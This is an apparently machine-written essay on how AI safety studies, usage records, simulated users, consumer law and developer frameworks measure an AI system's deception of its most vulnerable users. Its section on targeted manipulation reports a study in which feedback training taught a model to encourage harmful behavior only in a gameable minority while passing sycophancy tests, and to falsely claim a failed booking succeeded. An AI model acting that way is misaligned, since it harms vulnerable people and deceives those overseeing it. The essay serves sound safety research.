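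Some evidence still supports a weak general tendency. Teunisse (2022), in *The Gullible Person*, found that people with high scores on the Gullibility Scale also tended to believe in the paranormal and to be socially vulnerable. But these measures are largely questionnaires about attitudes and habits, and people who describe themselves as gullible in one may do so in the next. The proper test would be to expose the same people to lies, phishing emails, chatbots posing as humans and persuasive conversations, and none of these studies did that.

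Even if susceptibility to one kind of deception is moderately correlated with susceptibility to another, many of the people most vulnerable to one kind would not be among the most vulnerable to the other. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, about a third of the most vulnerable fifth for one kind would also be in the most vulnerable fifth for the other, compared with a fifth if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.6, about half would be.

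### Choosing a vulnerable group in advance

A short trial of the deception itself may identify vulnerable judges much better than a personality questionnaire. Among 100 judges with panel B's mix, 20 are fooled 70% of the time and 80 are fooled 20% of the time. The table compares ways of choosing 20 of the 100, assuming that StP-II would predict these fooling rates as well as it predicted the success of the AI advisers.

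| How researchers choose the 20 judges | Easily fooled judges among them | Expected fooling rate in fresh trials |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 30% |
| Highest StP-II scores | 6 | 35% |
| Fooled most often in four earlier trials | 14 | 56% |
| Perfect knowledge | 20 | 70% |

With StP-II, 14 of the 20 "vulnerable" judges would actually be resistant. The 20 together would be fooled 35% of the time, which would make the machine look almost as safe for vulnerable people as for everyone else, although it fools the truly vulnerable 70% of the time. A developer who reported only the high scorers' rate could reassure people without having tested many of the judges most at risk.

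The study would also need about 2,400 judges, with one trial each, just to have an 80% chance of detecting that the top fifth of StP-II scorers are fooled more often than the rest.

Earlier trials have drawbacks too. They may put people on their guard, and a trial with phishing emails may be little help in predicting who will believe a chatbot's medical advice. The trials should include true claims so that researchers can separate trust from an inability to tell true claims from false ones. Where practice would spoil the later test, a questionnaire about the kind of deception being tested is probably the best substitute, as the correlations for the MiSS suggest.

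Researchers should give any questionnaire or test of susceptibility before the machine can influence the answers. The participants with AI advisers filled in StP-II only at the end, when many had just learned that they had been wrong, which could have changed how they described themselves. Researchers should also set the cut-off for "vulnerable" in advance, as with any other subgroup.

### Age as a stand-in

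Age is easy to record, but older people are not consistently easier to fool. They did better than younger people at judging headlines. They did worse at recognizing machine speech in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and age made no detectable difference in Jones and Bergen's text chats.

In *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY*, Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) asked 213 people aged 24 to 78 to rate how profound various statements were, including meaningless ones that only sounded deep. Older people also did better here, and vocabulary explained part of their advantage. A panel of over-65s would probably be less vulnerable to such statements than a panel of students.

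The choice of outcome can reverse the result as well. Sultan and colleagues cite studies in which older adults shared more misinformation than younger adults, even though they are generally at least as good at judging whether news is true. Researchers who counted what people shared would call older adults the vulnerable group, and those who counted what people believed would call them the resistant one. (Fraud losses by age, a matter for the next section, also depend on how much money people have to lose.)

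The older adults in these experiments may not be typical either. Many studies recruit online, and people in their seventies who sign up that way are probably more used to the internet than others their age. People with dementia are unlikely to take part.

An average for older people can also hide a vulnerable minority. Suppose a machine fools 90% of older people 15% of the time, and the other 10%, who have some cognitive impairment, 80% of the time. The older group's average is 21.5%. If the machine fools every younger person 25% of the time, the older group looks safer, even though it includes all the people who are fooled most often. Researchers concerned about cognitive impairment should therefore recruit people who have it, with suitable safeguards, instead of older people in general.

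## Records of real-world harm and studies with simulated users

Even a study that recruits people with cognitive impairment will miss many people a chatbot could seriously harm, because they are rare or would never volunteer. AI companies can look for such people in records of real conversations. Researchers can also simulate users whom they could not ethically expose to a manipulative chatbot.

### What a panel of volunteers misses

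Suppose 7 people in 10,000 are in a state where a flattering chatbot could push them into a delusion. A random panel of 1,000 has about an even chance of including none of them. Researchers would need about 4,300 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 143,000 to expect 100, which is barely enough to estimate a rough rate for this subgroup. Even the 76,977 participants in the 2025 political persuasion experiments would include only about 54 such people.

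Real panels are not random samples either. People are unlikely to sign up for an online survey and finish it during a manic episode, and an ethics committee would rightly object to testing a manipulative chatbot on people who are suicidal. Most experiments also last only minutes, while a delusion may build up over weeks of conversation.

An experiment in which nobody comes to serious harm is weak reassurance. With n participants, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of serious harm is about 3/n. For 1,000 participants that is 0.3%, which would be 2.7 million people for a product with 900 million users.

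### Small shares of very large numbers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known figures from usage records. The company estimated how many users and messages showed each of three kinds of warning sign.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
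| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The shares of users are higher than the shares of messages because one flagged message is enough to count a user, and people in distress also send ordinary messages. For suicide, the message figure also includes implicit signs, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

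OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the percentages. If the October share of 0.07% still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The yearly total depends on how much the weekly groups overlap. It would be about 630,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 33 million if they were different people each week.

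Detector mistakes can also distort these estimates. OpenAI warns that finding a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms. A detector that caught 90% of real cases but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would flag about 0.07% of users even if the true share were only 0.02%. It could also flag 0.07% when the true share was 0.14%, if it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases.

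Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to rate both the chatbot's behavior and the user's condition in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One measure was *reality distortion potential*, a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. It was severe in 0.076% of conversations, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

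Those are numbers of conversations, not people. The 76,000 could come from 76,000 people with one such conversation each, or from a much smaller group who have several every day. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so we can't tell from their data which is true.

The overall average also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Attracting more programmers would lower the average even if the chatbot treated people with relationship problems as before.

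Sharma and colleagues compared their main classifier's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of the human's. But there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the classifier separates severe cases from moderate ones, which matters most for the tail.

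Time spent with a chatbot can be just as unevenly distributed. OpenAI reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 2% did so on a given day, they would account for at least 3.6 minutes of the average, or nearly a quarter of 15 minutes.

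Companies can also miss harms they aren't looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. Even a company that does search for such signs may miss those that OpenAI describes as "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

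### What usage records can't show about cause

Some people become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, so the 630,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania cannot all be counted as people ChatGPT made ill. Some may have been ill already and turned to ChatGPT for company, and it may have made some of them worse and helped others. Usage records have no comparison group, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

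Sharma and colleagues found more direct evidence in what users wrote. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, sometimes followed by actions such as ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, since people may not come back to tell a chatbot what happened. But these conversations don't show what users would have believed or done without Claude. Claude's most common mistake was to agree with beliefs users already had, and many users were looking for that agreement.

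Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

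A company could learn more about whether a chatbot causes harm by randomly assigning users to two versions of it and following them for several months. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. That estimate measures the model's responses, and harm to users may not have fallen by the same proportion.

Court cases give much more detail about individual users. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Such cases may establish how one person came to harm, but they can't show how common the harm is, because few people who are harmed will sue.

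### Being fooled often and losing a lot

The age group that looks most vulnerable to fraud depends on whether we measure how often people lose money or how much they lose. In the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2023, 44% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 25% of people in their seventies. But among those who had lost money, the median loss was $480 for people in their twenties, $803 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for people aged 80 or over.

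Even the first measure is not a fooling rate, because it covers only people who filed a report. Suppose that in each age group, 20 people in every 1,000 lose money and report it. If another 25 younger people and 60 older people report frauds that they saw through, the share of reports with a loss is 20/45 (44%) for younger people and 20/80 (25%) for older people. So the commission's percentages could arise if both groups were equally easy to fool but older people were more likely to report failed attempts.

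Losses also depend on how much money people have and what kind of fraud they encounter. In this invented example, three measures each pick out a different group.

| Group | Fooled in a year | Average loss per victim | Total loss per 1,000 people | Loss as a share of a victim's savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8% | $400 | $32,000 | 20% |
| Low-paid workers | 5% | $1,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
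| Retired people | 3% | $4,000 | $120,000 | 2% |

Students are fooled most often, retired people lose the most money, and low-paid workers suffer the greatest hardship. A bank that reimburses its customers would care most about the low-paid workers' losses. A test of whether a machine can deceive people would show only the students as vulnerable, because it measures how often people are fooled.

Repeat victims can be a minority of all victims and still account for a large part of the total. In the phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, repeat clickers made about half of the clicks but were only about a third of the employees who ever clicked. Even if extra training stopped repeat clickers from clicking at all, about half of the clicks would remain. The training might also miss the most damaging clicks, since one click by somebody who can authorize payments could cost more than ten by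 somebody who can't.

### How a model can learn whom to manipulate

The earlier calculation for targeted attacks assumed that the attacker chooses victims deliberately. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that ordinary-looking training can also produce targeting that nobody intended.

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

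In the targeting experiment, the simulated users sought therapy-like support and wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. A small minority were "gameable", meaning they approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behavior, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice.

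An invented example shows why training favors this behavior. Suppose the two groups approve of helpful and harmful replies at the following rates.

| What the model does | Approval from the gameable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everybody | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encourages harm for everybody | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages harm only for gameable users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

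A model that had to treat all users alike would get the highest average approval by helping them all. But a model that can recognize the gameable users gets even higher approval by giving every one of them harmful advice and helping everyone else. Its developer would see average approval rise by 1.2 points and might mistake this for a slight improvement.

The model identified these users from background information in the prompt, which in the main experiment implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that the result did not depend on this clue, which seems unrealistically obvious. Any other difference correlated with approval of harmful replies could serve the same purpose. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its reply.

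Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity did not reveal the problem. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on either measure. A larger benchmark would not necessarily help, because the model behaves badly only in response to clues that the benchmark may not contain.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behavior had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behavior. In another experiment, the model learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. After the researchers used a second AI model to filter out harmful conversations, the original model stopped making this false claim but began to talk users out of booking.

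The experiments show that this training method can produce targeting, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies, and no real people took part. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

Real products provide some evidence for parts of the mechanism. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it said had aimed to please users, including by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This supports the idea that user ratings encourage flattery, but not that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

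Sharma and colleagues likewise found that users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and to those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Approval was lower than usual when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted what they had done. User ratings may therefore reward harmful conversations unless users notice the harm.

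Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit bad replies, the researchers used the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies. This barely changed the share of bad replies. A preference model of this kind may therefore be safer than raw user ratings, but it did not reliably correct the problem.

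### The same advice for different users

A vulnerable person may be no easier to persuade than anyone else but have more to lose from following bad advice. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of vulnerability with simulated user profiles.

Researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money, using questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with one of the profiles.

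Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which counts as "safe". With a profile, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users but only about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability users. For medium-vulnerability users, the score fell to about 4 for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice.

An average over users could easily hide low scores among a few highly vulnerable users. If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and had a score of 3, and everyone else had a score of 5, the mean would be 4.9.

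People often describe their situation when they ask for advice, which could lead to safer answers. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. In one version they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another the facts that chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap.

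The study's main weakness is that a single AI model, given two sets of instructions, served as the raters both with and without the profile. Kempermann and colleagues did not check its ratings against human experts' ratings on a large scale. They find it somewhat reassuring that the pattern was the same for all three chatbots and both subjects, but the same judge rated them all, so any bias it had would affect every result. It might, for instance, give lower scores whenever the profile describes a vulnerable person, however good the advice. Asking it to rate answers that experts had written for those clients would test this. If good answers also scored 3, the judge would be reacting to the profile and not to the advice.

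### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulation solves some of the measurement problems that make human judges hard to compare. Researchers can give a simulated user the same conversation hundreds of times without it learning from earlier trials. They can also compare what the same simulated user believes with and without the conversation, which is impossible with a real person. They could therefore calculate a tail average of persuasion effects directly, though the result might not apply to real people.

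Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison with people in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They used MakeMePay, a test in which an AI model tries to get money out of its conversation partner. When OpenAI ran this test with another AI model as the target, GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time. In Fan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded with 32.4% of the people in the comparison group.

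This suggests that tests between AI models can overstate how easily people give in, but it doesn't show by how much. The comparison group had 133 people spread over three scenarios, so the 32.4% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The two tests also differed in other ways:

- People in the comparison group had just watched a video about the history of AI, after which their trust in AI fell, so they may have been warier than usual.
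- They knew that they would not really lose any money, which may have made them more willing to pay.
- They were US adults from an online panel, who may differ from the people fraudsters usually target.

Susceptibility can also change quickly. In the same study, a 15-minute tutorial in which people played the part of a language model in training reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42% across the three scenarios. A simulator that matched people before such a tutorial would not match them afterwards.

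How much a simulation's error matters depends on which summary is used. If simulated users were too easy to persuade by the same amount in every group, their mean would be wrong, but they would still show which group was most vulnerable. If they were accurate for students but much too easy to persuade for retired people, they could also get the most vulnerable group wrong. The result from Fan and colleagues concerns only the mean, so it can't show which kind of error is more likely.

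Running a simulation more often does not add new kinds of people. Kempermann and colleagues used three profiles for each vulnerability level in each of eight subject areas, so their study had 24 highly vulnerable clients. With a thousand runs for each, we could measure those 24 precisely, but we would learn nothing about a kind of vulnerability that none of them has. Different profiles may also behave too much alike if the same language model plays them all.

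Researchers could check a simulator by testing it against groups they can safely recruit. If it reproduced each group's average and the spread within each group, they would have more reason to trust its results for similar groups. People in a mental health crisis would remain the hardest case, because researchers should not run the experiment needed to validate a simulation of them.

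## The reference person in law, product safety and AI developers' thresholds

Courts and regulators can't experiment on people in a crisis either, but they still have to decide whom a rule should protect. They usually choose a reference person, whose reaction determines whether an advertisement is misleading or a product is safe.

### The average consumer in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses the average consumer as its default reference person. A sales practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to "materially distort" this consumer's economic behavior. A practice does this if it impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision enough to cause a purchase or other decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made.

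The average consumer is someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", not the mean of a panel. The preamble states that the test "is not a statistical test", and national courts must use their own judgment to decide how such a person would typically react. The standard is therefore partly about how careful people ought to be, and a court could in principle find a practice fair even though it misled most real buyers. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's highest court brought the standard closer to real people by ruling that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

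Courts can replace the default reference person in two cases. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, courts consider the average member of that group. Article 5(3) covers some groups that the trader did not aim at. Courts consider the average member of a "clearly identifiable" group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behavior and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Ordinary advertising exaggeration remains legal.

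These rules resemble subgroup rates, since even within a vulnerable group the standard is the average member, not the most easily fooled one. Credulity is an odd trait to include because it defines the group by how easily its members are fooled, so the group's average would be close to a tail average. But credulous people are hard to identify in advance, as the weak results for personality questionnaires suggest, so they may often fail the requirement to be clearly identifiable.

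Some parts of the directive don't depend on an average consumer. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including direct appeals to children to buy something. Courts must also take into account whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgment. That could apply to a seller who reads obituaries to find the recently bereaved.

### Two face creams

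Between 1934 and 1939, the cosmetics company Charles of the Ritz sold about $1 million worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream". When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to stop using the name, the company replied that no straight-thinking person could believe a cream would make them younger. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). It held that the law protected the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". A "capacity to deceive" was enough, so the FTC did not have to find anyone who had believed the advertisements.

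The judges relied partly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Soc.*, which contains the sentence "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious." This standard covers people who believe sellers too readily and those who can't tell true claims from false ones. But the 1944 decision depended only partly on credulous buyers. The judges also cited a dermatologist's testimony that "the average woman", after hearing so much about vitamins and hormones, might take the name literally.

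A similar dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, half a century later. Estée Lauder had sued a German competitor over a firming cream with "lifting" in its name, because buyers might expect the effect to last. German courts would forbid such a name if it misled about 10% to 15% of consumers. In *Estee Lauder Cosmetics* (2000), the EU court held that the test was what an average consumer would expect. It added that, at first sight, such a person "ought not to expect" lasting results, but left the final decision to the German court.

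Their reason was proportionality. Companies were selling the cream legally under the same name in other member states, so the judges had to weigh the risk of misleading some buyers against the free movement of goods. They applied the test to cosmetics where a mistake could not endanger public health. They also allowed the German court to commission a survey and decide what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban, so a statistic can still influence the outcome even though the test is officially not statistical.

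The FTC also moved away from protecting the most credulous. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) defined a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead consumers "acting reasonably in the circumstances" in a way that matters to their choices. The FTC quoted one of its own decisions from 1963, in which it said that a baker should not be liable just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

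A reasonable interpretation need not be the majority's. A footnote states that a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but gives no percentage. When a seller targets a group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. This gives more protection to terminally ill people who see an advertisement for a cure, and less to doctors who see one for a prescription drug.

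Two commissioners dissented from the statement. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, critics objected that it is harder to prove that an advertisement is "likely to mislead" than that it has a capacity to deceive.

The standards diverge on an invented magazine advertisement that promises a cream "lifts ten years off your face". A tenth of the readers are over 75, and 66% of them think the effect is permanent, compared with 6% of the other readers, so 12% of all readers are mistaken. Suppose that they all buy the cream because of this mistake.

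| Standard | Whose reaction counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US courts in 1944 | The whole public, including the credulous | Deceptive |
| German courts before the 2000 ruling | Any share of about 10% to 15% or more | Misleading |
| EU default | The average consumer | Probably not misleading |
| EU rule for vulnerable groups | The average reader over 75 | Probably unfair, if the company could have foreseen the mistake and the claim is not ordinary exaggeration |
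| FTC since 1983 | Reasonable consumers, including a significant minority | Unclear, because 12% may or may not be significant and their mistake may or may not be reasonable |

If the same 12% had no recognizable trait in common, the EU rule for vulnerable groups would no longer apply, because it depends on the misled readers forming a recognizable group. The result under the old German standard would stay the same, because that standard depended on a mean. The FTC might also judge the advertisement from the viewpoint of readers over 75, because its summary covers practices that affect a particular group as well as those aimed at one, although its examples all involve targeting.

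### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The first prohibition covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting somebody's behavior, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

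The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take their reference person from consumer law. Under the first prohibition, authorities should normally ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group that the system targets. But they may consider specific individuals if the average is hard to assess, for example because the manipulation is highly personalized or harms a particular vulnerable group. This exception matters for chatbots because they can tell each user something different.

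One of the Commission's examples comes close to protecting the most easily influenced users. A well-being chatbot encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water, and its provider could reasonably expect "certain users" to follow this advice and suffer serious harm. If the provider had not taken suitable precautions, the chatbot would violate the first prohibition, even if the provider never intended the harm. The Commission does not require a minimum share of users.

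The harmful aim also doesn't have to belong to a person, because the Commission counts objectives that the system itself pursues. This is relevant to the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful behavior among simulated users who seemed gullible or overdependent on it. The list in the second prohibition includes neither gullibility nor overdependence, and it omits the "credulity" that appears in the 2005 directive.

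The Commission also excludes loneliness from the second prohibition because anyone can experience it, though exploiting lonely people could still fall under the first. Poverty and migration status can count as vulnerabilities, and authorities may count even temporary unemployment. These recorded traits may be weak indicators of how easily a person is fooled. The second prohibition therefore works best when vulnerability matches social or medical categories.

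When authorities decide whether harm is significant, they can consider how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for children.

These interpretations come from the February 2025 text of the guidelines, which were formally adopted that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It needs no reference person because it depends on whether the person in the image consented, not on how a viewer reacts.

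### A safety factor in place of a vulnerable panel

Toxicologists can protect sensitive people without testing them. Traditionally, they find the highest dose of a chemical that causes no observed harm in animals. They divide that dose by ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some humans are more sensitive than others. If the animal dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable human dose is 0.5.

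The main objection to the factor for human variability is that it began as a rule of thumb. How many people it protects depends on how much people differ, which toxicologists often don't know. Suppose that the doses at which a chemical starts to harm people follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. A tenth of the typical person's harmful dose would still harm about one person in 2,200 if one standard deviation is a factor of two, and about one in 55 if it is a factor of three. The factor can also be needlessly strict for a chemical that affects everybody alike. Toxicologists can replace it with a better figure when they have good data on a chemical.

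A similar factor would work badly for deception. Multiplying a fooling rate of 30% by ten gives an impossible 300%, so the factor would have to apply to something else, such as the odds. Multiplying the odds by ten turns an average rate of 30% into 81%, both for panel A, where every judge's rate is 30%, and for panel B, where the most easily fooled judges' rate is 70%. The adjusted figure would therefore add no information about how much the judges differ. Toxicologists can check their factor against measurements of how people absorb and break down chemicals, but deception researchers have very few estimates of how much people's fooling rates vary.

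### The people and the statistics in AI developers' thresholds

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. The threshold concerns total harm, which depends on the mean harm per person and the number of people affected. It does not specify whose beliefs have to change, or by how much.

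The company has answered those questions only implicitly, through how it ran its experiments. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants from crowd-working platforms and compared average outcomes between groups. They chose outcomes milder than the "significant harm" in the AI Act, partly because seriously harming participants would be unethical. They also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to large harms to society. That is a good reason to report an average, but a system can also do great damage by seriously harming a few people, and these averages would not show that.

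Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, whether or not they worked, because they consider manipulation harmful in itself. The result depends on which users take part, even though this measure, like the list of practices that are always unfair under EU law, seems to need no reference person. A model that manipulates only certain users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would look harmless if the study included none of them.

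The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. Its description of this risk focuses on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group is an unusual worst case, because a minister or a bank's head of payments may be very hard to fool, but a single mistake by one of them could do enormous damage. The code also mentions exploitation based on legally protected characteristics. It does not prescribe a statistic, and developers define their own levels of acceptable risk.

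OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a persuasion category. To reach the highest level, a model had to be able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The reference person was close to the most resistant member of the public. A model that could always convince a fifth of people, but never anyone else, would not have reached that level, though it might have reached a lower one. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, removing persuasion from the categories it tracks and leaving it to other safeguards, such as its usage policies.

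OpenAI's later figures on psychosis, suicide and emotional attachment cover a clearly defined population, everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week. But the company did not say what share of users in distress would be unacceptable.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made no commitments on persuasion because the company considered the risk too poorly understood. The 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues reports the share of conversations with severe problems, which shows more of the tail than an average rating would. But it counts conversations rather than people, and it sets no limit either.

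None of these thresholds includes a rule for a model that has little effect on average but a large effect on one group. Two developers could therefore follow their own rules and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, if one tested it on typical adults and the other on people with cognitive impairments.

### Which legal reasons apply to a test

The main argument for using the average consumer as the legal standard is that protecting every credulous buyer would keep useful products off the market and make honest sellers liable for strange misunderstandings. This is no reason to leave vulnerable people out of a test, because a test doesn't ban anything. The argument does apply when a company or regulator uses the result to decide whether to release a model, because withholding the model may deprive everybody else of a useful product.

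It makes sense to limit liability to foreseeable harm, since it seems unfair to punish a company for harm it could not have predicted. But one purpose of a safety test is to predict harm. If developers tested only groups already known to be vulnerable, their tests would not reveal other vulnerable groups.

Liability may discourage testing, because a developer that measures a high fooling rate among older users can no longer argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may be exploiting people's vulnerabilities if it does nothing despite knowing that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to harm them seriously. The directive reduces the incentive not to test because its standard is what a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee, so ignorance is not always a defense.

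The rule for targeted groups applies to tests more directly. If a company designs a chatbot for teenagers, an average over adults is a poor guide to its effects. But the legal rules on targeting don't cover every case, because a criminal may use a general-purpose chatbot to target people the developer never had in mind.

Letting the most credulous judge decide what an AI system may say could block legitimate speech, which is the best reason not to do it. Suppose a chatbot accurately describes the side effects of an antidepressant. Out of 1,000 users, 990 understand their treatment better, but ten get scared and stop their medication. A rule that always protected the most easily misled reader would forbid the answer and deprive the 990 of accurate medical information. It could also forbid satire, fiction and ordinary political argument. The AI Act avoids part of this problem, since the Commission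 excludes lawful persuasion from the prohibitions.

Judges in advertising cases have to choose between these users because everyone sees the same advertisement. A chatbot could give all 1,000 users the same facts and add a warning not to stop suddenly, or ask a frightened user another question. But it would have to recognize vulnerable users to adapt its answers to them, and a model that can recognize them can also learn to manipulate them.
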